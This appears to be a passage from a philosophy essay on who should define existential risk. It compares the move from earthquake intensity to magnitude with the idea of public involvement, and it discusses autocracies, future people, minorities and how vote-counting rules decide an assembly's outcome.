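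Early seismologists ranked earthquakes by intensity, meaning how strongly the ground shook in a particular place and what damage it did. The ten levels of the Rossi-Forel scale described effects that people cared about, such as "general panic". Residents of earthquake zones took part in the measurement by sending in reports, which scientists used to map where the shaking had been worst. The maps helped people decide where and how to build.

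But nobody could show that the step from level III to level V was the same size as the step from VII to IX. The signs also disagreed, so one earthquake could get different levels at the same spot depending on whether an observer went by the instruments, the buildings or the people. In 1935, Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, its magnitude:

M = log₁₀(A/A₀),

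where A is the largest movement on a seismograph's record and A₀ is the movement that a standard small earthquake would produce at the same distance. If the needle swings ten times as far, the magnitude goes up by one. Keiiti Aki later provided a firmer physical basis with the "moment" of an earthquake, which is the area of the fault that slipped, times the distance it slipped, times the stiffness of the rock. Seismologists could now compare earthquakes anywhere in the world and use the results to learn about the Earth's interior.

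Seismologists changed what "earthquake size" meant so that they could measure it successfully. The new number describes what happened at the source, possibly far underground, and is of little use to someone who wants to know whether her street is safe. Ohnesorge concludes that researchers who want measures to follow the public's values may have to give up either the measurement or those values. Successful measurement often requires a new definition, and the new definition often can't serve the purposes that made people care about the old one.

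He uses "measurement" in a demanding sense, which requires scientists to justify comparing differences, as they can with temperatures, and to show that different instruments agree. He doubts that anyone has done this for wellbeing or mental health, so a project like the one at Turn2us can't show that coproduction is compatible with successful measurement in his sense. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that public involvement may reduce technical quality somewhat, but they think leaving the public out has drawbacks too. For example, patients may say that an ability is crucial to their lives, but statisticians may then drop the question about it because the answers don't fit the rest of the scale.

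The objection applies only if existential risk is enough like earthquake size. The two are alike in that Greaves's test needs measurement in Ohnesorge's sense, because researchers must compare the size of one loss with the size of the loss from extinction. But no physical quantity underlies the value of the future. Seismologists set aside the public's concerns and found a physical quantity that every observatory could check, whereas philosophers who set aside the public's values would find only their own. The best justification for excluding the public therefore doesn't apply to existential risk.

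The extinction-only definition is a little more like magnitude. Researchers can ask whether anyone would survive an impact or an epidemic without first deciding how much the future is worth. Public approval of the definition wouldn't interfere with their calculations, as long as the number of survivors was estimated by researchers and not decided by vote. The public could also ask for a second category to cover collapse or tyranny, just as people in earthquake zones still needed to know about intensity. Seismologists returned to residents' reports in this century because they needed them to predict and reduce damage.

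Ohnesorge agrees that measures need legitimacy, and he doesn't present seismology as a model. He wants a standard that lets researchers depart from the public's values while they develop a measure, as long as the result eventually serves the public's interests. For existential risk, that standard would protect scholars who experiment with definitions, but it would give much less protection to a ministry that had started spending money according to one.

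### Who counts as the public?

In 2025, the V-Dem Institute, which tracks democracy around the world, estimated that 72 percent of humanity lived in autocracies. If the UN General Assembly voted on a definition, those people's governments would vote on their behalf. Excluding those governments would make the vote more democratic in one way, but it would leave most of the world's people without even poor representation.

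A lottery only partly bypasses the rulers, because someone in a dictatorship may not feel free to tell strangers on a video call that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. This is one of the main points on which the definitions differ, so fear could distort the result. Anonymous votes would help. Coleman and colleagues kept their survey in China anonymous and didn't ask about political affiliation, which makes honest answers more likely, but people filling in an anonymous questionnaire can't argue with each other.

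Future people can't take part, but others can try to speak for them. When the Japanese town of Yahaba drew up long-term plans in 2015, it asked some residents to speak as if they were living in 2060. An assembly could do something similar, and this may well make its members less short-sighted. Someone speaking for people in 2060 can at least assume that they will still want clean water, but someone speaking for people a million years from now has to make up what they are like, and a transhumanist and a farmer would probably give different answers.

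The definition also affects who belongs in the group that would authorize it. A ban on human enhancement, for example, could affect an enormous future population of posthuman successors, but they have a claim to a say only if humanity includes more than *Homo sapiens*. We can't ask everyone affected to choose the definition, because we need a definition to know who they are. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and it arises for nations too, since people can't vote on who may vote in the first election.

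Without guessing future people's values, we can still leave them able to revise the definition. Extinction or a permanent tyranny would take that ability away, so the living have a reason to treat both as grave dangers on future people's behalf. That reason doesn't settle whether a technological plateau is also a grave danger, because people on a plateau could hold another assembly.

A definition can also leave out minorities among people alive today. For the people of a low-lying island, the permanent loss of their country may be the end of their world, yet no standard definition of existential risk would count it. An assembly could try to protect such groups by requiring near-unanimity, but with a threshold of 85 percent, fifteen of 105 members could still lose every vote. Requiring full consensus would let a single member block any definition. Organizers could instead publish the minority's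 objections with the result, so that an official who used the definition would know whom it left out.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Each of these choices affects the outcome, so someone could demand that the public approve the procedure too. But the public would need a second procedure to approve the first, and a third to approve the second. Cairns observes that "the buck has to stop somewhere," because finding out what the public values also requires value judgments.

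Even the way an assembly counts votes can decide the matter. Suppose 100 members rank three definitions (the numbers are invented).

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Extinction only | Ord | Bostrom |
| 35 | Bostrom | Ord | Extinction only |
| 25 | Ord | Extinction only | Bostrom |

If the definition with the most first choices wins, the assembly adopts the extinction-only definition, with 40 votes. If the members compare the definitions two at a time, Ord's wins, because 60 prefer it to the extinction-only definition and 65 prefer it to Bostrom's. The members' preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the counting rule determines which definition the assembly adopts.

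Some procedures are still fairer than others. People can agree that choosing participants by lottery is fairer than asking the organizer's friends, even if they haven't agreed on a procedure for making decisions. National democracies also began without a perfect mandate, and they rely on later elections and amendments to correct their founders' mistakes. A definition of existential risk could start the same way, with a fixed date for different organizers to review it.

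Organizers could also use several procedures and compare the results. If a randomly chosen assembly, a vote of governments and careful surveys all led to the conclusion that humanity must avoid extinction, it would hardly matter which procedure had the best claim to represent everyone. But if the results differed on permanent tyranny or a technological plateau, an official who adopted one of them could not honestly say that humanity had chosen it.
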